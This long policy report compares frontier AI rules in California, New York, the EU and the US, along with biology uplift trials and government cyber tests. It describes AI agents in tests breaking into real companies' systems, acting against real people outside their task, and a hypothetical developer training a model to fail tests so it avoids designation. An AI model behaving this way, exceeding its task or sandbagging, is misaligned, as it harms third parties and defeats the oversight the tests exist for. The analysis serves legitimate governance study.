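SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and uses third parties to assess both. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that involved no third-party evaluators could comply by saying so, unless its framework promised to involve them. The law does not prescribe particular standards for assessing risk or forbid the release of a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

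Late amendments to the California bill removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a California Legislature analysis, and added the exclusion for public information.

Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of covered models and developers, and must consider whether people other than the developer could verify them. The review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, which is much harder to verify than a company's revenue.

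New York requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer handles the same subjects. Large developers must also give a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services a statement of their ownership and contacts. The office can make rules, so it could add more specific requirements.

In both states, a company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one in New York. The European maximum is much higher for large companies, at €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

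### One test result under the three texts

A hypothetical company has an annual revenue of $5 billion and has signed the EU code. It has trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to release it in February 2027, when all three sets of rules will apply. Testers have the model attack 20 isolated networks with its safeguards off. It takes control of 12 when a skilled operator directs it and two when it works alone. The company's own framework sets the threshold for dangerous cyber ability at ten networks without an operator's help, so the model is below it.

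Under the EU code, the company would have to explain to the AI Office why a threshold that ignores human operators keeps the risk acceptable, which would be difficult because the code's cyber entry covers help to human attackers. If the company changed the threshold to include operators, the model would exceed it. The company would then have to show before release that its safeguards make the risk acceptable, with a margin for error. It would need external evaluators unless an exception applied, and its report to the AI Office would have to include both results. Experts could still disagree about whether results on 12 test networks are evidence that the model could help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks, since that depends on how well the networks were defended.

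**Under SB 53**, the 12 networks would probably fall outside the cyber clause because an operator was in charge. The other two could matter only if they pointed to a foreseeable and material risk of harm on the scale the law specifies. The company would publish a summary of its assessment and could release the model if it had followed its framework. It might be able to omit the figure of 12 from the summary, although the law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

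Under the RAISE Act, the same definition would lead to the same conclusion about the model. The company would need to keep a current statement on file with the state. Because the Act requires a detailed framework, a reader would be more likely to notice that the threshold does not account for operators.

The rules would differ again if somebody misused the model after release. If a criminal directed it in an attack that caused $2 billion of damage, the company would have five days to report the model's involvement under the code, or two if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. It would probably have no duty to report the attack in California or New York. If the model did the same damage without supervision, the company would have 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York.

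### Should developers set the thresholds?

One argument for leaving thresholds to developers is that they can update them faster. The EU's figure of 10²⁵ operations made sense when legislators chose it, but the code's chairs soon considered it likely to become too broad. The chairs suggested reviewing the code about every two years, whereas a company can change its threshold as soon as a new kind of test appears. California and New York both require large developers to publish any material change to their framework within 30 days, with a justification, so outsiders can at least see what has changed.

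Developers also know their own models best and can test them long before release. A unit of 36 people could hardly design thresholds for every frontier model and keep them current.

As with the American and British guidance, the objections are that results are hard to compare and that companies grade themselves. In the example above, a second company that counted attacks directed by an operator would report the same model as dangerous. The state laws also reward cautious drafting rather than cautious testing. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so strict and precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. The EU code reduces this problem by requiring measurable tiers and a justification that the AI Office can challenge.

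In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent auditors with secure access to companies' confidential information. They distrust companies "checking their own homework", but doubt that governments alone would have the expertise and agility to do the job. Auditors could choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's, which would address self-grading better than either state law does. But they would still need a standard to judge against, and two auditors who chose different standards could disagree just as two companies can. Some federal bills and model laws would instead have the government define levels of hazard.

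### Rules in other jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Sixteen of the 20 have provisions in at least three of the four areas it covers, which include risk assessment and incident reporting, but the provisions differ in legal force.

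Only 22% of the mapped provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Several have set up bodies to test models, but almost none of these bodies has the power to act on its findings. Prohibitions address what a person does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Most are therefore conduct rules, which authorities can usually enforce only after someone has broken them.

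Whether European standards will spread to these places is uncertain. Schwab and colleagues describe the view that the standards may not spread, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full paperwork only in Europe. They also cite the opposing argument that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that a separate version for each market would cost too much.

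## Laboratory trials of how much AI helps novices in biology

Whether a model "significantly" lowers the barriers to making a weapon, in the EU code's wording, depends on its users as well as the model. The most direct test is an uplift study run as a randomised controlled trial, in which novices are randomly assigned to work with or without AI. Such trials are slow and expensive, so evaluators mostly rely on cheaper measures such as test questions. AI has looked much more helpful on those measures than in the largest laboratory trial.

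### The 2025 trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants came from the Boston area and were mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. They worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model viral reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, so they had to work out a method and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

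- The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific databases, and could read online forums but not post. The team blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results.
- The 77 people in the AI group had all of that plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The trial tested what the models could do without safety classifiers. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups. The staff assessing the samples did not know which group each came from. The team registered its main outcome in advance, so it could not switch to a more striking one later.

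That outcome was completing all three core tasks, and hardly anyone managed it.

| Outcome | AI group | Internet group | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | −1.4 points |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 13.5 points |
| Cell culture, the 128 who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 17.2 points |

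The 95% confidence interval for the first ratio, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubling it. If a rule forbade models from doubling that chance, this trial could not show whether they broke it.

The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters, whom the team surveyed separately, expected 12% and 27%. Because the real rates were so much lower, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. By a standard formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need this many people in each group:

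7.84 × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 317.

That is about four times as many as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, whose participants already spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory in total.

The secondary results are more favourable to AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. Cell culture came closest to significance, and the difference was significant among people who attended regularly. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated the effect of AI on a typical task at about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. When they broke four of the tasks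 into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

The AI group sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to find AI less helpful, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped.

Even a clear success would not have shown that a novice could carry out a whole project, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks as separate exercises.

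### A pilot at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, had already run a similar but much smaller trial. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the AI users and one of the others finished on the first attempt. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four of the AI users and three of the others had finished. Specialists also helped people who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

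The Los Alamos team concluded that its procedure was too easy because most people could do it without AI, and it recommends tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete. Hong and colleagues' core sequence met that condition, but almost nobody with AI could complete it either. A useful task has to fall between these two in difficulty, and the only reliable way to find one is to test tasks on people first, which adds time and cost.

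Romero-Severson and colleagues would rather describe how people use a model than test for a statistically significant effect. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice, for example, volunteers kept getting instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. Developers can learn a lot from such descriptions about where AI help fails, but they are less useful to a company that has signed the EU code and has to decide whether its model has reached a risk tier.

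The team estimates that a study of this kind takes weeks to months, too long to repeat for every new model. It suggests running a few large trials to find exactly where AI makes a difference, then building automated tests for those points. Nobody has yet published such a test based on the 2025 trial, though its step-by-step records would be an obvious place to start.

### Grading written plans

Gupta and colleagues' threshold exceedance framework has people write attack plans instead of doing laboratory work. The study covered 527 non-specialists, 139 of them in biology. Specialists rated 19% of the model-assisted biology plans as showing expert-level instruction, above the team's 10% pass mark for that criterion. The plans still fell short of material uplift. Technical and operational experts separately estimated the chance that a model-assisted biology plan would cause mass casualties,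 and the lowest of their average estimates was 2.6%.

An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scale (ten percentage points for a probability). It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one.

The ten-point requirement is clear, but it can exclude large relative gains when success is rare. If AI had doubled success on the core tasks in the 2025 trial from 6.6% to 13.2%, the gain would have been too small to meet it. The 13.5-point gain in cell culture would have met it, although it was only a 1.25-fold increase. A rule on uplift therefore has to specify whether the threshold is a ratio or a difference. A ratio seems better for mass-casualty weapons, because doubling the number of people who could make one would matter even if the number stayed small.

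The framework's main limitation is that nobody carries out the plans, so the scores are experts' forecasts. It is also not especially quick, because although participants needed only a day or two, the team invited more than 7,000 people to find them. At least four experts rated each plan, for a total of at least 736 gradings for the 184 biology plans alone. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI could grade the plans first, with experts checking the results.

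### ABC-Bench

A *benchmark*, a fixed set of test tasks for models, requires no novices. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on three computer tasks: writing code for a laboratory robot, designing DNA fragments, and getting around DNA suppliers' screening. A program scores the answers from 0 to 1. Developers can run such a benchmark on every new model, and several large companies already use *ABC-Bench*.

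For comparison, the team paid biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience $200 a task. Between 9 and 13 biologists did each task, and each could spend up to five hours on it. They worked 175 hours in total.

| Task | Experts' average | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment design | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Screening evasion | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Robot code | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Every model beat the median expert on every task for which it had a usable score. But three of the eight refused all the questions on screening evasion, and a fourth refused more than 90% of them. Liu and colleagues left refusals out of the scores, so these four models have no reliable score on that task.

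The expert scores probably understate what experts can do. All three tasks called for programming, but biologists normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated tool or by hand. Some experts lost marks through coding errors, even though the team had required two years of programming experience. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend letting experts use their usual tools.

The benchmark cannot show whether a novice could get the same performance from a model or use its answers. In a follow-up that partly addresses the second question, the team had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write code for a real robot while a person described the set-up and passed on error messages. All three attempts produced the intended DNA. Lack of manual skill may be less of a safeguard when a machine does the handling than it was in the 2025 trial.

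| Study | What it measures | What it cannot show | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Whether novices complete laboratory tasks | The effect of newer models, or of an effect too small for 153 people to reveal | Eight weeks of laboratory work, with results six months later |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | How novices use AI at the bench | The size of any effect, with ten people | Weeks to months |
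| Gupta and colleagues | Whether experts rate AI-assisted plans more highly | Whether anyone could carry out the plans | A day or two per participant, plus recruitment and grading |
| Liu and colleagues | What a model can do by itself on a computer | Whether a novice could make use of it | Automated, so practical for every release |

### Why the results differ

The age of the models does not explain the gap between results on computer-based tasks and results in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written and programming problems and largely the same generation of models that Hong and colleagues used. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores available, novices with AI did better than experts who had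 only the internet. The study was small, with ten people from outside the sciences and 47 with scientific or technical training, but an effect that large would be hard to attribute to chance.

The most obvious difference is hands-on skill. Sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy may be easier to learn from video than from text, which would fit YouTube's high ratings.

Novices also make poor use of the information models can provide. Experts write the benchmark questions in precise technical language and include the relevant details. A beginner at the bench may not know which details matter or notice when an answer is wrong. On one of the trial's tasks, the models often gave incorrect recommendations, and the AI group requested the correct materials no more often than the internet group. Zhang and colleagues found that even on the computer tasks, models working alone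 often outscored the novices using them.

The scoring matters too. ABC-Bench gives partial credit, while the trial's main outcome counted only people who finished all three core tasks.

One reading of this evidence is that benchmarks exaggerate the danger. If a model that outscores virologists on a written test does not measurably help a student finish an experiment, a high score is weak grounds for restricting it. The review article *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) partly supports this view, describing limited practical skill as a significant barrier for non-experts.

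The trials may instead understate the danger, because they test older models and may leave out the people who would gain most from AI. The 2025 trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 arrived two weeks before the end, and developers had released newer models by the time the results came out in February 2026. A trial of this size could also miss an unusually capable novice. If one novice in 100 could use AI to do something exceptional, a group of 77 would have about a 46% chance (0.99⁷⁷) of including no such person. People with training in a neighbouring field, whom the trial largely excluded, might also gain more, since the same review suggests that they could use AI to bridge gaps between disciplines.

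The trial itself showed little sign of these exceptional users. Hong and colleagues could compare subgroups only in cell culture, the one task with enough successes. They found no evidence that AI helped people more if they had stronger reasoning skills, more background in biology or more experience with AI. Heavier users of AI did no better than lighter ones. These comparisons were exploratory and could easily have missed a few exceptional users.

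The first reading fits the evidence better for mid-2025 models used by true beginners. Extending it to the models of late 2026 would be a mistake, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Their trial is most useful as evidence against treating a benchmark score as a measure of uplift.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

A developer has to decide before each release and cannot wait for a trial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report released with those models in September, sets out two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon", and CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

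Novice trials and benchmarks are both relevant to CB-1. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models lists a test of virology knowledge as a CB-1 evaluation. CB-2 concerns teams that already have skill and money, so a study of undergraduates provides almost no evidence about it.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities, although the largest public trial had not shown that AI helps novices finish the work. The choice was cautious but defensible, given how much the models had improved since that trial. The decision affects who can use which model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, which divert some requests to a weaker model, while biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos.

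A model may run without the safeguards its developer decided it needs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August that its biological classifiers had been off for about 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026.

Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which comes from an exercise in which people worked with the model on difficult scientific scenarios. In one scenario, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with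 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" by the model.

Judging by the time savings alone, the model would seem to do much of an expert's work. Anthropic gave more weight to the poor feasibility scores. That makes sense for a threshold about replacing experts, but an outsider could not have predicted the decision from the threshold's wording. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision and asks what higher number would have changed it.

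The wording of the threshold for novel weapons has also changed. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the revised version covers only the replacement of scarce experts and leaves out other ways a model might help. He expects companies to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if the model hasn't technically crossed it. That flexibility may produce sensible decisions, but it gives third-party evaluators no fixed threshold to test.

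An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, also accepts Anthropic's conclusion about that model but criticises how the company reached it. The evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three judging the chemical weapons work. The reviewers estimate that human participants in one automated task had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may have been too low. They are most concerned that Anthropic disclosed no third-party check of its chemical and biological findings, although it gave outsiders access to assess other risks.

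Mowshowitz doubts that this approach would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. Each model does modestly better than the last, but someone may find a way around the failures of judgement that now limit the models. That could happen after release, because software that lets a model plan and use other tools can raise its ability without changing the model itself. Evaluators could repeat quick automated tests as such software appears, but models already have perfect scores on two of the three ABC-Bench tasks, so those two cannot show further improvement.

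## The classified US cyber tests of 2026

The US government's threshold for advanced cyber capability is classified, so outsiders can't debate its wording as they can with Anthropic's published thresholds for biological weapons. The government's threshold stems from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. In April, Anthropic had previewed a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find complicated software flaws and develop ways to exploit them.

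### What the order asks developers to do

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could submit models for assessment. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, were responsible for the work and had to consult several other offices, including NIST.

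A model that reaches the classified threshold is a *covered frontier model*, and the order contains no other definition of the term. A developer that takes part would do the following:

1. It asks the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model.
2. If the answer is yes, it gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
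3. It works with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which could be well before the public does. For example, a company planning to give a model to selected banks and hospitals on 1 March 2027 might have to give it to the government by 30 January. The order sets no time limit for deciding whether the model is covered and no interval between early access and public release, so a developer cannot work out the total delay from the text. An earlier draft asked for access up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cites Politico.

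Every step is voluntary. The order does not authorise a mandatory licence, permit or advance approval for new models, and it does not require safeguards on a covered model or forbid its release. It is therefore a capability rule whose only direct consequence is a request for access. A separate section directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. That section is a conduct rule based on existing criminal law.

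The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. Developers may also be less free to decline than they seem. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5, and other companies could reasonably wonder what would happen to them if they refused to take part.

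### Who decides

The order directs the agencies to "determine the threshold at which an AI model should be designated" as covered, and assigns "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, who must consult other officials. This could mean the Director sets the threshold, decides whether each model is covered, or both. The difference matters to a developer that wants to challenge a result, because a mistake in the threshold affects every model, not just the one whose result is being challenged.

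A developer that disagreed with a designation could withdraw from the framework, but the order gives it no way to appeal or to have someone else check the result. The order's closing provisions also rule out any right that a company could enforce against the government in court.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

The government was already testing models before the order. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements in August 2024, which CAISI has since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

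These agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because testing a model's abilities requires it. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

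According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The order's threshold concerns only cyber capability, so it would not cover a model that was very helpful to weapon-makers but poor at hacking. The administration did not disclose the terms of the agreements or what it might do about a bad result, and TRAINS did not disclose its benchmarks.

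CAISI has published some results for Chinese models. It assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine widely used public benchmarks and one internal test. In July it assessed Kimi K3 with the AI Security Institute. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) names the benchmark, ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It also gives 95% confidence intervals for the scores. Outsiders can therefore examine the choice of benchmark and judge whether a gap between two models is larger than chance would explain.

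American companies that submit unreleased models have commercial secrets to protect, which may explain some of the difference in openness. It is less clear how CAISI's work relates to the NSA's. NIST's announcement makes CAISI the industry's primary point of contact for testing, but the order does not mention CAISI, so developers cannot tell from the two documents whether a CAISI test would count towards the NSA Director's decision.

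### What became public in August

On 3 August, a White House official announced that the government had finalized the tests. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results. The announcement came days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during testing. Participation was voluntary for developers, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

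The benchmarks and the threshold are classified. The framework for how developers and agencies deal with each other is unclassified, but the White House did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The order also called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, which had opened in July under the name GOLD EAGLE without a public list of participants.

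Protect Democracy (2026), a non-profit group, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. Its complaint quotes a White House official saying that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. The first release was 132 pages long, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost all of the content was blacked out. The administration later refused to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

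### Reasons to keep the tests secret

The order does not explain why the benchmark is classified, but there is good reason to keep at least the tasks secret. Once a test is public, its tasks and solutions can end up in the training data for new models. Scores then rise even if the models are no better at attacking systems they have not seen.

Developers could also cheat to lower their scores. Most benchmarks reward high scores, but here a high score can lead to designation. Suppose the threshold is 50 tasks out of 100 and a model can complete 60. A developer that had seen the tasks could train the model to fail 15 of those 60. The model would score 45 and avoid designation, although it would be just as good at breaking into real networks. A company could also avoid designation by not taking part, but it might prefer to look cooperative.

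A realistic test may also help attackers. Tasks based on the NSA's knowledge of live cyber operations could reveal methods or flaws that few people know about. Even a general list of the skills being tested might show a foreign intelligence service what the NSA considers important.

These reasons apply unevenly across the parts of the system.

| Part | Status | Could publication help someone cheat or attack? |
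|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Classified | Yes, in both ways |
| Threshold | Classified | A developer could aim just below it, though this is difficult without the tasks |
| Review procedure | Outline in the order, framework unpublished | Probably very little |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Unpublished | An impostor could try to meet them, but would still have to pass identity checks |
| Names of trusted partners | Unpublished | Thieves would know which organisations had the model |

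Protect Democracy accepts much of the case for secrecy and is not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It has asked for the framework's text, the names of participants, the terms on which they take part and the process for granting access. Even a complete win in its lawsuit would therefore not allow outsiders to check the test itself.

### What secrecy costs

A benchmark's scoring program may reject a correct answer, or its test network may contain an easy route that the designers overlooked. Outside specialists often find such errors once a test is public. The NSA has its own specialists, but they may share the assumptions of the colleagues who wrote the test, and nobody outside government can see how often they find mistakes.

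Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to plan, especially new ones. If a new company's model broke into half of the company's own test networks, the company could not tell whether the NSA would consider that advanced. It would have to ask, and leave room in its schedule for a 30-day review that might never happen. Protect Democracy argues that companies "cannot know what is asked of them". That describes new companies better than the three that reviewed a draft, for which it is too strong, and the order allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

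Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as covering models whose developers do not release their code. If that is right, the framework leaves out models that anyone can copy, even those with the same abilities as a covered model. The order makes no such exception, and outsiders would need the framework's text to confirm whether the framework does.

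After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI and independent evaluators published detailed accounts of what had happened. Protect Democracy points out that these evaluators cannot know whether the government's classified tests check for the same kind of failure. A benchmark that measured only how well a model attacks when told to would miss its tendency to break into systems without instructions.

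The group's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that a secret process was "fertile ground for corruption". The complaint presents favouritism as a possibility the public cannot rule out, but does not allege a specific case. IAPS takes a milder view and recommends balancing transparency and congressional oversight against national security. It notes that the order does not specify which factors will determine the threshold or how many of them the government will publish.

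### Turning nuclear expertise into a classifier

One way to use secret knowledge without publishing it is to build a classifier with it. In 2025, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, helped Anthropic build one that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.

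NNSA staff first spent a year testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. They then listed signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon, keeping the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, which turned it into a classifier. Because Anthropic could not share its users' conversations and the NNSA could not share everything it knew, Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels, and Anthropic revised the classifier in response.

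In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures also reveal the mix of prompts. The classifier missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts and made no other mistakes, so a total error rate of 3.8% means that the concerning share was:

3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73%.

According to FedScoop, the test used more than 300 prompts. If it used about 300, roughly 80 were harmless. The test produced no false positives, but by the rule of thumb for such results, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 80, or nearly 4%. That would mean almost 400 false alarms in 10,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. A larger set of harmless prompts would have given a tighter limit.

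The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of real traffic. Events in the Middle East had led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. Anthropic identified them as harmless using a second step that summarises several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught prompts from the company's own red team, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but Anthropic gives no detection rate for real traffic, which would be hard to measure because nobody knows how many worrying conversations went unflagged.

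The project let a company use official expertise and produced error rates that the public can question. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the list of signs and the prompts remain private. The method would also be harder to apply to hacking, where legitimate and malicious requests look much more alike.

### Britain's published cyber results

The AI Security Institute tests models from some of the same companies as the American agencies do, and it publishes many of its scores. On its expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, The Decoder reported. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about half the time. The difference between the top two was within the margin of error, so the test did not establish which was better.

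The institute also estimates how the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability is changing. In November 2025 it thought that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the AI Security Institute had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and two newer models then beat that trend. A doubling time of eight months means growth of about 2.8 times in a year, and one of 4.7 months means nearly sixfold growth:

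2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9.

At that rate, a threshold that only the most capable models met in August 2026 might cover ordinary models a year later. The executive order requires the agencies to develop and maintain their benchmark, but outsiders will not know whether the agencies have changed the threshold.

By May, the newest models were starting to exceed the limits of the institute's tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, so the institute built harder *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where a model must chain many steps together. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for the hardest range, which has stronger security controls than the earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run without human help, while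 GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, never solved it. The speed of progress surprised the institute, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The model's cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

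Readers can use these details to judge how much weight the result deserves. Twelve successes in a row are fairly strong evidence of a high success rate on this range. If the true rate were 78%, a run of 12 would happen only about 5% of the time (0.78¹²). But the rate could be lower on a version without the setup error, and lower still against a well-guarded company, since the range had no defenders. If the same error occurred in a classified test, a developer might learn only that its model had been designated.

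| What a rule or test has to fix | The tests under Executive Order 14409 | The test of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Act | "Advanced cyber capabilities", with the tasks classified | Breaking into a simulated company network |
| Actor | Not disclosed | The model alone |
| Baseline | Not disclosed | No formal baseline, but scores for other models |
| Pass mark | Classified | None |
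| Amount of testing | Not disclosed | 12 attempts |
| Judge | The Director of the NSA | The AI Security Institute |

The AI Security Institute has also disclosed a serious failure of its own. In August it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone outside their task and used their internet access to act against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing around the start of October, after it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests live and reconsidered their design.

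British practice shows that a government can publish results and known errors while keeping some details of its methods confidential. This only partly solves the American problem. The British institute has no pass mark, and a high score has no legal consequences for the developer, so companies have little reason to train a model to do badly. An American developer that wants to avoid designation has more reason to train a model this way, and the NSA would need to keep more of its test secret.

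### Outside assessors with security clearance

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposes keeping the benchmark classified but bringing in another set of experts. Liu reads the order as having the NSA Director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it. She argues that this weakens the framework's credibility because no outside party with the right expertise can catch errors.

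The proposed assessors are federally funded research and development centres, which do technical work for the government under long-term agreements. Examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The centres already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. They do not depend on money from AI developers, so they have no financial stake in whether a model is designated. The Defense Department would choose which centres could act as assessors, and federal agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision.

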